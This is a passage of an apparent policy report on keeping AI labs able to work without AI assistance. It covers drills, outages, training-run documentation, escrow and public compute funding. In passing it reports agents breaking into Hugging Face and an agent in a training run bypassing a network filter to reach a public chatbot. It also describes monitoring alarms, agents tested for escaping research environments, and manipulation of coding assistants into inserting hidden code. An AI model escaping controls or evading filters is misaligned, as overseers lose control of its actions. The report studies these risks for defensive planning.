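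The pipeline fault should come from how two teams' software interacts. Suppose one team's software starts saving accented letters in a different format, and another team's filter discards the affected documents as garbage. Neither program crashes, and each looks correct to its owners. The only visible symptom is that the model gets slightly worse at French. An engineer working alone could find such a fault eventually, but finding it in two days requires the teams to know whom to ask and be able to read each other's logs.

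For the kernel, correctness has to come before speed, because a fast kernel that gives slightly wrong answers could spoil weeks of training. A pass mark of half the original speed could be enough. If the kernel accounts for 20% of the time in each training step, running it at half speed makes the step only 20% longer, which a laboratory could tolerate for a while. The rebuilt kernel may be slower than that, because Mythos Preview far outdid skilled people in Anthropic's speed-up exercise. But that exercise involved a whole program and gave people less than a day, so the result doesn't translate directly to a week's work on one kernel. The laboratory could use even a poor score to estimate roughly how much extra computing time it would need to work without AI.

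The last drill is the closest to the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, since the team has to make every design decision again. It may use compilers and a general numerical library but no complete training program, whether public or internal. A suitable model would have one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learn from 20 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

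6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 83 hours for one full attempt, and 64 of them would need a little over an hour. The allowance of 1,700 processor-hours therefore covers about 20 full attempts, including failed ones.

Averaged over two years, the full series of drills would take one set of participants about 97 working days a year between them, or two fifths of one engineer's time. It would use about 2,450 processor-hours a year, equivalent to 15 minutes on a cluster of 10,000 processors. The organisers' time would be extra, and Google's experience suggests it could be considerable. Even so, the time and computing required are a weak objection to drills of this size. It would be better to start with the restart drill alone, as Google started with simple tests of individual services, and add the others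 once people had seen some benefit.

### An hour without Codex

Real outages test the same abilities as organised drills. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stopped working at about 3:46 p.m. California time. The web version, command-line tool, plug-ins and programming interface all failed. 新智元's *OpenAI黑色星期五！Codex全面宕机，硅谷码农提前“过节”* (2026), a Chinese news report, collected users' posts and put the outage at 68 minutes.

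Three users who wrote about the outage did not describe picking up the stalled work by hand. Yuchen Jin, an engineer at the software company Databricks, had four long tasks running and went to the gym when they all stalled. A user in China, where it was Saturday morning, spent a long time changing settings and upgrading the software before discovering that the service was down. Another had been clearing disk space with Codex and feared that the errors meant it had deleted something important.

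These reactions don't show that users couldn't have continued their work without the service. People who post jokes about an outage aren't a representative sample, and going to the gym on a Friday afternoon is sensible when the service will probably be back within the hour. Anyone taking over four half-finished tasks might have spent that whole hour reading what the agent had done. It is more worrying that some users took so long to work out that the fault wasn't on their own machines. A drill, or just a clear notice, could easily reduce that confusion.

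Laboratories could get better evidence from records they already keep. They could compare the number of changes engineers merged during each outage with the number in the same hours of the previous week, and separately count the changes made without AI. An outage that lasted most of a working day would be the most informative, because engineers would lose more time by waiting for it to end.

### OpenAI's pauses

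OpenAI also deliberately cut its researchers off from some uses of its own models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to frontier research but attributed them to the work of meeting its new security standards, so they don't measure what researchers lost by working without the models.

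Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

A second pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter on the 20th and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*. Inference means running a trained model. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training and internal inference resumed on 1 October. This was 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's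 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Neither Singh nor The Tribune reports how OpenAI's staff worked during the pause, but there are signs that they still used AI. The pause applied only to the most capable models, and its wording apparently let staff ask even those for advice, as long as the models used no tools. When Codex failed on 25 September, during the pause, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, replied to Jin that he had blamed the bad Wi-Fi on his plane, according to 新智元. He had evidently been trying to use Codex, although his remark doesn't reveal which model or for what. OpenAI also used AI in the work of ending the pause. The Tribune reports that it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and that it repaired the weaknesses they found before training resumed.

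The September pause may not have reached ordinary programming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes the research stage, where the company trains, tests and uses models in closed environments, from internal deployment, where employees use models for practical work. "Internal inference" could refer to either. Older or more restricted models most likely filled at least part of the gap, so the episode doesn't show how well the laboratory could run without AI.

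The first pause suggests that such events create extra work for people. In August a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one unnamed person in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. If that is right, people planning for an AI shutdown can't assume that every engineer will be free to take over the agents' work, because many will be repairing whatever caused the shutdown.

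OpenAI has since set up a procedure that could serve as a drill with little change. When its monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI could plant both false and genuine alarms and have the teams judge them without AI. It would then learn how often people reach the right answer in 30 minutes when they can't ask a model that might itself be under suspicion.

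### What a weaker model can replace

These events make falling back to a weaker model look like the natural response to losing the best one. It is also more productive than working without AI. Suppose the current model multiplies an engineer's output by four, as Anthropic's staff estimated, and an older one doubles it. Falling back to the older model would leave the laboratory with half its normal output, compared with a quarter if it used no AI. A manager who expects nothing worse than outages would be right to fund a good fallback before a reserve of engineers who can work without AI.

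The fallback has to be independent of whatever failed. Codex's users lost every route to it at once, so an older model behind the same login would not have helped. They could have used a competitor's service or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The fallback model is the nearest thing a laboratory has to a black-start generator, and it needs the same kind of test. Someone should regularly start it with the main service disconnected and confirm that the hardware, passwords and software it needs are still available.

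Losing trust in a model is harder to plan for than an outage, because the older models kept as a fallback may be suspect too. OpenAI's new monitoring covers all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as Sol, which predates its flagship, Astra. The company evidently thinks that models older than its newest need monitoring too. The further back a developer must go to find a model it trusts, the less useful that model is, and it may also struggle with code that newer models wrote.

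A laboratory could measure how useful a fallback model is by running the same drill with three comparable teams, one unassisted, one with the fallback model and one with the current model. If the team with the fallback restored the training run nearly as fast as the team with the current model, outages would be a poor reason to maintain an unassisted reserve. If the unassisted team failed altogether, the laboratory would know that it had no way to restore a run if it could no longer trust any of its models. It should rotate the conditions between teams, since one unusually good engineer could decide the result.

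### Routine, scale and scarce compute

People learn to pass a drill that never changes, and some find ways round it. When Google simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data centre near its headquarters in Mountain View, several teams moved their services to the computers under their desks. This failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters, which was close to the imaginary earthquake. *Weathering the Unexpected* recounts that the outage also disabled the systems that check people's identities, which locked most teams out of their computers. In a drill without AI, a team could similarly try to get round the test by copying an agent's advice into its notes the night before. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the date secret and drawing faults from recent real incidents. They could also repeat one old fault each year alongside a new one. If scores rose only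 on the old fault, the team would be getting better at the drill rather than at recovery.

Small systems are a more serious limitation, because many faults appear only at scale. If a job on 10,000 processors has one hardware failure a day, a copy on 64 processors will have one about every five months. The organisers can cause failures artificially, but only the kinds they have thought of. A test environment may also have different settings from the real one, which Google found makes the test results less realistic. A team that passed all four drills on the ladder might still not know what to do when a network slows down under the load of a full-sized training run.

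Grid operators have a similar difficulty, since they can't black out a region for practice. The black-start standard lets them verify a restoration plan by analysing real events or running simulations instead. A laboratory could likewise save the logs and measurements from a real crash on thousands of processors, remove the explanation, and have a team diagnose the fault without AI. This exercise would take almost no compute, and nobody would have to invent a fault. However, it would test only diagnosis, not recovery, because the team couldn't try a repair and see what happens.

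Only a full-scale test would cover both. Using a cluster of 10,000 processors for one day takes 240,000 processor-hours, about 100 times as much as the ladder uses in a year. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that is $480,000, not counting the delay to other training. A laboratory could hardly do this every quarter, but it could run the test when the processors are less busy, such as after maintenance, when engineers have to bring the cluster back up anyway. A pause in training like OpenAI's would be another opportunity, if enough engineers could be spared from the security work.

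## Writing down how machine-learning infrastructure works

A team restoring a training run by hand will often need to know something that a colleague worked out two years earlier, and that colleague may have left. If an AI agent worked it out, perhaps no person ever knew it. Better records are an obvious remedy, and most engineers would mind them less than having to work for a week without Claude. But records can help only to the extent that people can write the knowledge down.

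### What people learn by running a training job

Meta published an unusually frank account of how its researchers trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 graphics processors in late 2021. The faults are still instructive, although the model is long obsolete. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months and made the team swap out more than 100 machines. For each restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

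Divergence was harder to deal with. The loss, the measured error that training is supposed to reduce, would sometimes shoot up instead. The team found that a run could recover if they went back to the right earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of data changes the model. They noticed that when the loss shot up, a scaling factor that stops very small numbers from being rounded to zero tended to collapse, and the signals in the model's last layer tended to grow sharply. So they looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals would shrink.

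Zhang and colleagues also list things that didn't work. They switched to a simpler optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model in response to its errors), but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor rescued some runs but not others. They left out parts of a large text collection because these seemed to make training less stable in a much smaller model. A successor who saw only the final settings would not know why that text was missing and might well put it back.

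Like the planted pipeline fault in the drills, some hardware faults give no error message. A processor can return a slightly wrong number, and engineers may find out only by running the same calculation on two machines. Software can do similar damage. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on training the three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, mentions a bug in tensor parallelism, the technique of splitting one calculation across several processors, that "quietly sabotages your training". The team also had to restart a run after a trillion tokens. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the full training took 24 days on 384 processors and covered 11.2 trillion tokens. At that speed, a trillion tokens take about two days and 20,000 processor-hours, while an engineer could write a one-page warning for the next team in an hour.

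### Procedure, demonstration and practice

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can put into words. Bisht and colleagues, who draw on his 1966 book, give the example of an experienced researcher who can see that a curve has the wrong shape but can't fully explain how. An engineer watching a training run may likewise judge correctly that a jump in the loss will pass, but be unable to state a rule.

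The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found that nobody succeeded using published papers alone, and that those who succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one. Collins later distinguished knowledge that is hard to write down from knowledge that people merely haven't written down, because they keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge that covers both kinds. A laboratory should distinguish them, because it can recover what people merely haven't written down by asking the right questions, while knowledge that is hard to write down takes practice to acquire.

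Restarting a training run after a hardware failure is a procedure that engineers have mostly handed to software. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters on about 16,000 processors, the run failed 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours, and software handled 99% of the failures.

A written procedure can only partly cover how to choose a checkpoint after a training run diverges. Anyone can check whether a scaling factor is above 1, but judging which way a noisy curve is heading takes practice, and graphs and screen recordings of good and bad restarts would teach this better than a written rule. It is even harder to teach someone which of twenty possible causes to check first when nobody has seen the failure before.

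Hugging Face calls training language models a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. This is practitioners' opinion rather than a measured result, but it fits what other companies found when they scaled up. Jiang (2024) reports that ByteDance had long experience with large clusters and smaller models, yet met unprecedented difficulties when one job had to run on tens of thousands of processors.

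### Copying a bomb from the documents

The best-known evidence that documents alone don't preserve a capability comes from nuclear weapons. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories and compared the histories of the countries that had built a bomb. They argue that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them later would have to repeat something like the original invention.

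People at the start badly underestimated how much they didn't know. In *Knowing Machines*, which includes the study as a chapter, MacKenzie recounts that the first plans for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and most of their hardest problems were in practical engineering.

The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American bomb. A spy had supplied a detailed diagram and description, but the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. The project's leader recalled that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain had an even better start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and helped to write a manual from memory. Its bomb still took five years and ended up with a different design. American officials later alleged that China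 had given Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to make it work.

Written knowledge has limits inside the laboratories too. One American designer tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and gave up because it was "too dynamic". MacKenzie's interviewees thought a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, working beside senior designers who reviewed every proposal. Two estimates put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at only about fifty and about seventy.

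This evidence is less conclusive than its reputation suggests, as MacKenzie largely concedes. The Soviet and British teams also had to produce the nuclear material, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress hands-on experience, although colleagues who favoured a ban didn't dispute its importance. The first test in every programme outside the United States seems to have worked, and three of the four countries that moved on from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had.

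A famous experiment seems to point the other way. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information, and they succeeded (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). But they did not have to build it. Iraq later tried to build one, with a thorough collection of published research and a good deal of foreign equipment. Its engineers still needed time to learn how to use what they had bought, and had not finished by the Gulf War of 1991 (Mackenzie and Spinardi, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*).

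The documents did help the Soviet team, which could pursue fewer approaches at once because it knew which one had worked. A machine-learning laboratory should get more from its records, because it can copy code and data exactly, which no factory can do with a metal casting. Teams that have never met already pass on a great deal this way. Hugging Face notes that the Chinese company behind Kimi K2 began with the architecture of a competitor's model, DeepSeek-V3, and that anyone who starts from scratch has to rediscover every problem. The comparison with weapons is closer for the physical cluster, and for engineers who have to change a system rather than rerun it unchanged.

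### What a newcomer could rebuild from public records

Several groups, including Meta and Hugging Face, have published records of how they train models. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with the data and code behind them. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, plans and runs its experiments in public, including the ones that fail. The researcher Andrej Karpathy writes programs, such as nanoGPT and nanochat, that train a working language model and are short enough for one person to read. The judgements in the table are inferences from what each record contains.

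| Record | What it contains | What a capable newcomer could rebuild | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B logbook | Day-to-day notes by the engineers on call | Little from the notes alone, but they show how a team reacts to failures | An explanation for readers who don't know the systems |
| Hugging Face's playbooks | Explanations, experiments and some failures | A small or medium-sized model | Experience of jobs on many thousands of processors |
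| OLMo and Marin | Code, data and experimental results | A close copy of a published model, given enough computing power | Knowledge of any company's private systems |
| Karpathy's programs | Short, complete training code | A small model on one machine | Nearly everything about running a cluster |

Meta (2022) hoped its logbook would teach newcomers details that research papers rarely capture. By July 2022 the company had given 668 organisations access to the model, but the uses they proposed, such as protein design and translation, required a finished model, not the ability to train one. Two other texts are better evidence that people read the logbook. *ML Engineering* (2024), an online handbook, ranks such logbooks among the best sources for learning to deal with unstable training, and lists several others from 2021 to 2023. *Lessons from OPT logbook* lists design choices recorded in Meta's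 notes, including one that the team made because it couldn't get a newer component to work with low-precision arithmetic. None of this shows that anyone rebuilt a system from the logbook.

Raw notes are also hard to use. The logbook is 114 pages long, and an engineer in an emergency wouldn't have time to comb through it. In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood calculated from published figures that the job was doing useful work between 52% and 59% of the time. The range is wide because the run took 63 calendar days but a member of the team gave its length as 56, and Lockwood hadn't searched the logbook to explain the missing week.

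Hugging Face organises its guides by topic, which makes them much easier to follow but means they take far more work to write. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* reports that an earlier guide drew on over 4,000 experiments and took more than six months. The newer guide has recommendations updated to early 2026. CERN's *Dr Lewis Tunstall* announces a lecture on this material by a Hugging Face researcher. Hugging Face also lists an article that uses nanochat to teach the basics of language models.

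The clearest case of rebuilding concerns the later stages of training, which turn a raw language model into an assistant that can reason. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri describes following the SmolLM3 recipe alone, on a single machine with eight processors, and finishing in weeks. In the last stage alone, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 37% to 72%. The copy was not exact because the machine had too little memory for the longest examples in one stage. Siri removed them and suspects that this distorted the results.

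The result is encouraging, though it comes from the researcher's own company. Siri had Hugging Face's data and settings as well as its explanations, and already knew the field. The project also started with a base model that Meta had trained, so it skipped the stage that needs the most computing power and produces many of the faults that people learn to fix only through experience. A beginner at a frontier laboratory would have a harder task. Megatron-LM, a widely used program for large training runs, has about 93,000 lines of core code, and Hugging Face rates it hard for beginners.

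### A documentation programme

A laboratory would need a different kind of record from these, because its engineers would use it to keep their own systems running under pressure. The example programme below is for a training team of 40 engineers.

The written record starts with a decision log. Whenever someone changes a setting that affects a large run, they write half a page on what changed, which alternatives the team tried and what would justify reconsidering. Entries about abandoned ideas matter most, since the code contains no trace of them. People should write entries the same day, because a private log written after a successful launch would suffer from the same "rosy retrospection" that Hugging Face admits affects published reports.

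Fault reports cover every failure that software didn't fix by itself. The engineer attaches the graphs and describes the first symptom, each wrong guess in order, the test that isolated the cause, and the repair. Companies often leave out the wrong guesses because they look embarrassing. But they are the most useful part for a beginner, since they show how an expert rules out possible causes.

Once a month, a preceptor talks a junior through a real fault while recording the screen and the conversation. The recording should keep the junior's questions, since later beginners will probably have the same ones. Engineers already record talks about old failures, such as one on OPT-175B that the conference series @Scale hosts, but a speaker who already knows the cause will usually leave out the time spent looking in the wrong place. Recordings are slow to search, so each needs a short index of symptoms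 with timestamps.

A laboratory should interview everyone once a year instead of relying on exit interviews, because once someone resigns, it may get only one day with them before they join a competitor. The interviewer would do better to go through the last twenty faults in the engineer's area and ask which ones nobody else could have fixed, and why, since asking people to write down everything they know produces very little.

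Finally, the laboratory tests the documents on outsiders. Two engineers from another team get a real task, such as recovering a small copy of the training job after a divergence, and must do it without AI assistance, using only the documents. Unlike the team drills, this test is meant to expose faults in the documents, so the outsiders should be competent but ignorant of the system, much like the three physicists Livermore chose. A second pair gets the same task and may also question the system's regular engineers for one hour. If only the second pair succeeds, the documents lacked something the regular engineers knew, and somebody should write down their answers. If the second pair also fails, more documentation probably won't help, and the laboratory needs more people with practice.

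If each of the 40 engineers spent an hour a week on the programme, that would add up to one full-time job. An editor to chase missing entries and delete outdated ones would be a second, so the programme would take about 5% of the team's time. Each round of tests would add four working weeks.

### Secrecy and escrow

A complete account of how a frontier laboratory trains its models would be valuable to a spy or a competitor. The laboratory can keep the account private and limit each team to the parts it needs. But the right people must be able to open it in an emergency, when the system that checks their passwords may be down. A printed copy in a safe would be enough for the most important pages.

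Publishing an edited version is risky because readers may be able to work out what the edits were meant to hide. In its logbook, Meta referred to its cloud provider only as "cloud" or "CSP". Lockwood identified the provider as Microsoft Azure, partly because a related logbook referred to the same tools by their original names, including "fixmyazure".

Escrow is a possible compromise, in which a third party holds the record and releases it only under conditions agreed in advance. Some software buyers already arrange this for source code, in case the supplier goes bankrupt. For a frontier laboratory, the conditions might include insolvency or a government order after a serious loss of control. The recipient might be a public evaluation body or a company that takes over the systems.

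A sealed deposit could easily be incomplete or years out of date, so the holder would have to run the outsider test on a sample of it. The deposit would also give thieves a second target. Even a perfect deposit would have the weakness MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, because the recipient would have the documents without the people. An escrow agreement would be more useful if it also paid a few engineers familiar with the systems to be available for a year after a release. It would be of little use for routine outside checking, since an evaluator needs to read the documents before anything has gone wrong.

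### Records that go out of date

Infrastructure changes so fast that much of what engineers write about it will soon be wrong. Meta's notes on restarting machines by hand describe work that software now mostly does. Reasons tend to stay useful longer than commands, which is an argument for recording why people did something and leaving the exact commands to scripts that the laboratory tests every night. Reasons can also become outdated, as many later models use a number format that doesn't need the scaling factor that gave Zhang and colleagues trouble.

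An outdated page can be worse than none, because someone may follow it during an overnight outage. Each page could therefore name an owner and the date a person last followed it successfully. After six months without a success, the page would carry a warning, and after a year the editor would archive it. This would keep the record small and easier to check.

### Documentation that AI writes

Having AI agents write the documentation would save engineers time and spare them tedious work. The agents also have access to every change as it happens. This is probably the right choice for routine reference pages.

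An agent can supply a sensible reason for a decision that people made for some other reason, or for none, and readers may not notice. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (de Freitas, Alves and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54 Reddit threads on how graduate students use AI. The main worry was that people accept its output without checking it. In one case, four of the ten sources in a bibliography did not exist. Reddit threads can't show how common this is, but an invented explanation in a manual would be much harder to spot than an invented book. If the laboratory had shut down its models because it suspected sabotage, it could hardly trust instructions that those models had written.

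Agents could still draft pages, marked as unchecked until a person had carried out the steps without AI. A team that receives a thousand such pages a week can't check them all, so it should concentrate on the few dozen it would need in a shutdown, covering access, storage, restarts and the most common silent faults. People should write those pages themselves. This takes longer, but engineers who try to explain a system soon discover which parts they don't understand.

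### Helping AI to replace the authors

Records that help a newcomer also help an AI system. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* describes a package of instructions and scripts for training models, including guidance on which processor suits a given size of model. The package, which is much like a good guide for junior engineers, lets Claude submit training jobs to rented processors and monitor their progress.

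Accounts of failure may be especially valuable to AI because published research contains few of them. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 chemistry study in which researchers trained a machine-learning model partly on unpublished failed experiments. The model picked better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. Fault reports and records of abandoned settings would give a laboratory's agents the same kind of information about training runs.

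Engineers whose jobs are at risk have a reason to keep their best tricks private, because a written record could help AI agents do their work. The laboratory could promise to keep the record away from its agents and out of their training data, but the agents would do worse work without it, and staff would have trouble verifying that the promise was kept. Staying silent also gives engineers little protection, since agents already work in the same code and read the same logs, and it may mainly hurt colleagues. Engineers can't count on tacit knowledge to protect them for long either, because an agent that can run thousands of small training jobs gets plenty of practice of its own.

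The laboratory could make a more credible offer by tying the writing to a job. It could guarantee the people who write the most important pages a place in its unassisted reserve for a fixed number of years, and pay them to teach from those pages. It would then have both the documents and people who could use them, which took the Soviet bomb designers four years to acquire.

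## Public money for academic compute and doctoral training

Trained teams and good records inside a laboratory don't help the academics and government evaluators who have to check its claims. Most of these academics and evaluators learn their skills at universities, which can't teach anyone to run a large training job without enough processors to run one. Several governments now pay for processors and for doctorates in AI, mainly to speed up research and widen access to it. None of the programmes described here is designed to preserve the ability to work without AI assistance.

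Public funding for academic compute and doctoral training could help preserve a machine-learning workforce able to work without AI assistance, but only if the public computers are big enough for realistic training jobs, students learn by running those jobs themselves, and some graduates work outside the frontier laboratories.

### What governments have funded

The most ambitious American plan is *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force. The NAIRR would give researchers and students computing power, data and software. It would cost $2.6 billion over six years (about $430 million a year), according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023).

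The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, began a much smaller pilot in January 2024 that combined existing public machines with donations from companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre that will run a single national portal and train users. That is $7 million a year for coordination and support rather than processors. For comparison, the whole NSF office that funds research computing spent $249 million in the 2025 fiscal year (NSF, 2026).

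The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) describes it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's AI infrastructure. It still has no permanent status in law. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2026 to provide that status, but Congress had not yet passed it, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

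| Programme | Money | Capacity or users | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | $35 million for the operations centre; public bodies and companies contribute the computing | About 900 research teams and educators since January 2024 | Moving from pilot to long-term service |
| Leadership-Class Computing Facility, Texas | About $457 million | Planned as the largest supercomputer at an American university | Due to open in the 2027 fiscal year |
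| Isambard-AI, Bristol, the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource | About £225 million | 5,448 processors | Open since July 2025 |
| Doctoral training centres in AI, UK | £100 million for the 2019 round and £117 million for a later one | About 1,000 student places in the 2019 round; 12 centres in the later one | Later centres still training students |
| Empire AI, New York State | More than $400 million at launch, including up to $275 million from the state | Shared by universities in the state | Running since 2024 |

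Funding has been unreliable in both countries. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of promised computing, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Within a year it had promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030 and revived a cancelled supercomputer in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress assigned $234 million of emergency money to the NSF account that pays for large facilities such as the Texas machine. President Trump cancelled the money because he judged that it wasn't for emergency needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

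For 2027, the White House requested $81 million for the Texas supercomputer but proposed cutting NSF's budget by 54%, its computing directorate by 63% and its AI spending by 32%. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, reports that NSF estimates the number of people directly involved in its work would fall by 69%. If Congress accepted the request, universities would get a new supercomputer but have far fewer students to train on it. Congress rejected a similar request the year before.

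The administration has pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed scientific research, while overall federal research funding is expected to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money may help scientists get more done with AI, but it wouldn't by itself train anyone to build or repair a model without AI assistance.

### How large a job a university can run

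The public machines in the NAIRR pilot are small by a frontier laboratory's standards. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of them had Nvidia's H100 or similar Grace Hopper processors in January 2026. The five had 1,360 of these processors together, and the largest had 608. Meta used about 16,000 to train Llama 3. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, estimates that the early pilot allocated about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. That would probably have been enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

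However, a student can see hardware fail without a frontier-sized cluster. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on all 608 processors of the largest machine would stop about every three and a half days, and a job that filled Isambard-AI would stop about every nine hours. A student who ran the smaller job for two weeks would probably deal with about four failures. They would get practice restarting a real job under some pressure, though they would not see the network problems that appear only on tens of thousands of processors.

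Universities rarely let one team use an entire machine for two weeks. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, lists the possible need for consortia on the largest projects among the lessons of the pilot's first year. For example, several doctoral programmes could share a two-week run and put 20 students on call in shifts. The run would take about 204,000 processor-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to roughly $410,000, or $20,000 a student. This is expensive for a course, but students can otherwise get this experience only inside a company or on a few large academic projects.

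### What one student receives

Ordinary teaching allocations are far smaller. Dahan and colleagues show instructors how to request computing time with the hypothetical example of a 150-student course. Each student gets 20 hours on half an A100, an older Nvidia processor, for a final project. The example indicates what the organisers consider a reasonable request.

The one-billion-parameter model from the longest rebuilding drill takes about 83 hours to train on one H100. An A100 that sustains 150 trillion operations a second would need about 222 hours.

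| Source of computing time | Processor-hours | Full attempts at the model |
|---|---|---|
| One student in the example course | 20 on half an A100 | 0.05 |
| Allowance for the rebuilding drill | 1,700 on H100s | About 20 |
| A pilot award to the biochemist David Baker | 5,000 on a system with A100s | About 22, if the award counts hours on single processors |
| A donation to the pilot by the cloud company Voltage Park | 1,000,000 on H100s | About 12,000 |

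NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes Baker's award, which was for his own research and not for training language models. NSF also announced the Voltage Park donation.

The student in the example course could train a model with 200 million parameters on four billion tokens, but only once. That is enough to learn how the code fits together, but it leaves only about two hours for anything that goes wrong, and the Trio experiment suggested that people learn a lot by fixing mistakes. A student who can't repeat a failed run also has a good reason to have an AI agent check everything first.

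At $2 an hour, the drill's allowance of 20 attempts would cost about $3,400 a student, and Voltage Park's donation alone would cover nearly 600 students. Teaching people to train small models would therefore cost far less than the task force's $2.6 billion plan, which was meant to support research across the whole country. Most of the computing time in that plan had little to do with learning to train models.

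Access rules may matter more than the amount of computing available. Researchers who apply to the NAIRR pilot can wait up to three months for a decision and another one to three weeks to get started, and they must use their allocation within 12 months. Reviewers consider the team's experience, and Dahan and colleagues advise applicants to show that they have worked at a similar scale before. Favoring experienced teams is sensible when machines are scarce, but it shuts out the people who most need the experience. A newer start-up allocation, which lasts up to three months and takes two weeks to review, makes it easier for beginners to get access for the first time.

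Students may also use NAIRR without learning to train language models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that it has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, on projects such as identifying crop pests and planning cancer treatment. A project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette is much closer to outside checking. Researchers there tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. Reviewers at the laboratories would need to know about that kind of fault, which the researchers found without working for a laboratory.

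NAIRR depends on companies, which complicates its use for independent checks of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies that contribute access to their models, and representatives of every provider sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. An applicant who wants only government-funded machines can ask to keep the proposal hidden from the companies, which helps protect researchers who plan to examine their models. Companies can also stop donating, and by January 2026 the pilot listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

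### The public cost of a graduate

Students cost much more than their computing time. NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, which covers all the sciences, pays a student $37,000 a year and the university $16,000, for three years of a doctorate:

3 × ($37,000 + $16,000) = $159,000

Assuming 80% of fellows finish, the public cost is about $199,000 per graduate. This leaves out the other two or three years of a typical American doctorate, which the university or another grant has to cover. The UK's 2019 round of doctoral centres cost £100,000 a place, or £125,000 per graduate assuming the same completion rate, for courses that usually last four years. Companies and universities also contributed.

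At these prices, the computing time allotted to the drill would add only about 2% to the cost of an American fellowship. A government that wants more people who understand training should therefore give priority to funding more students over buying more processors.

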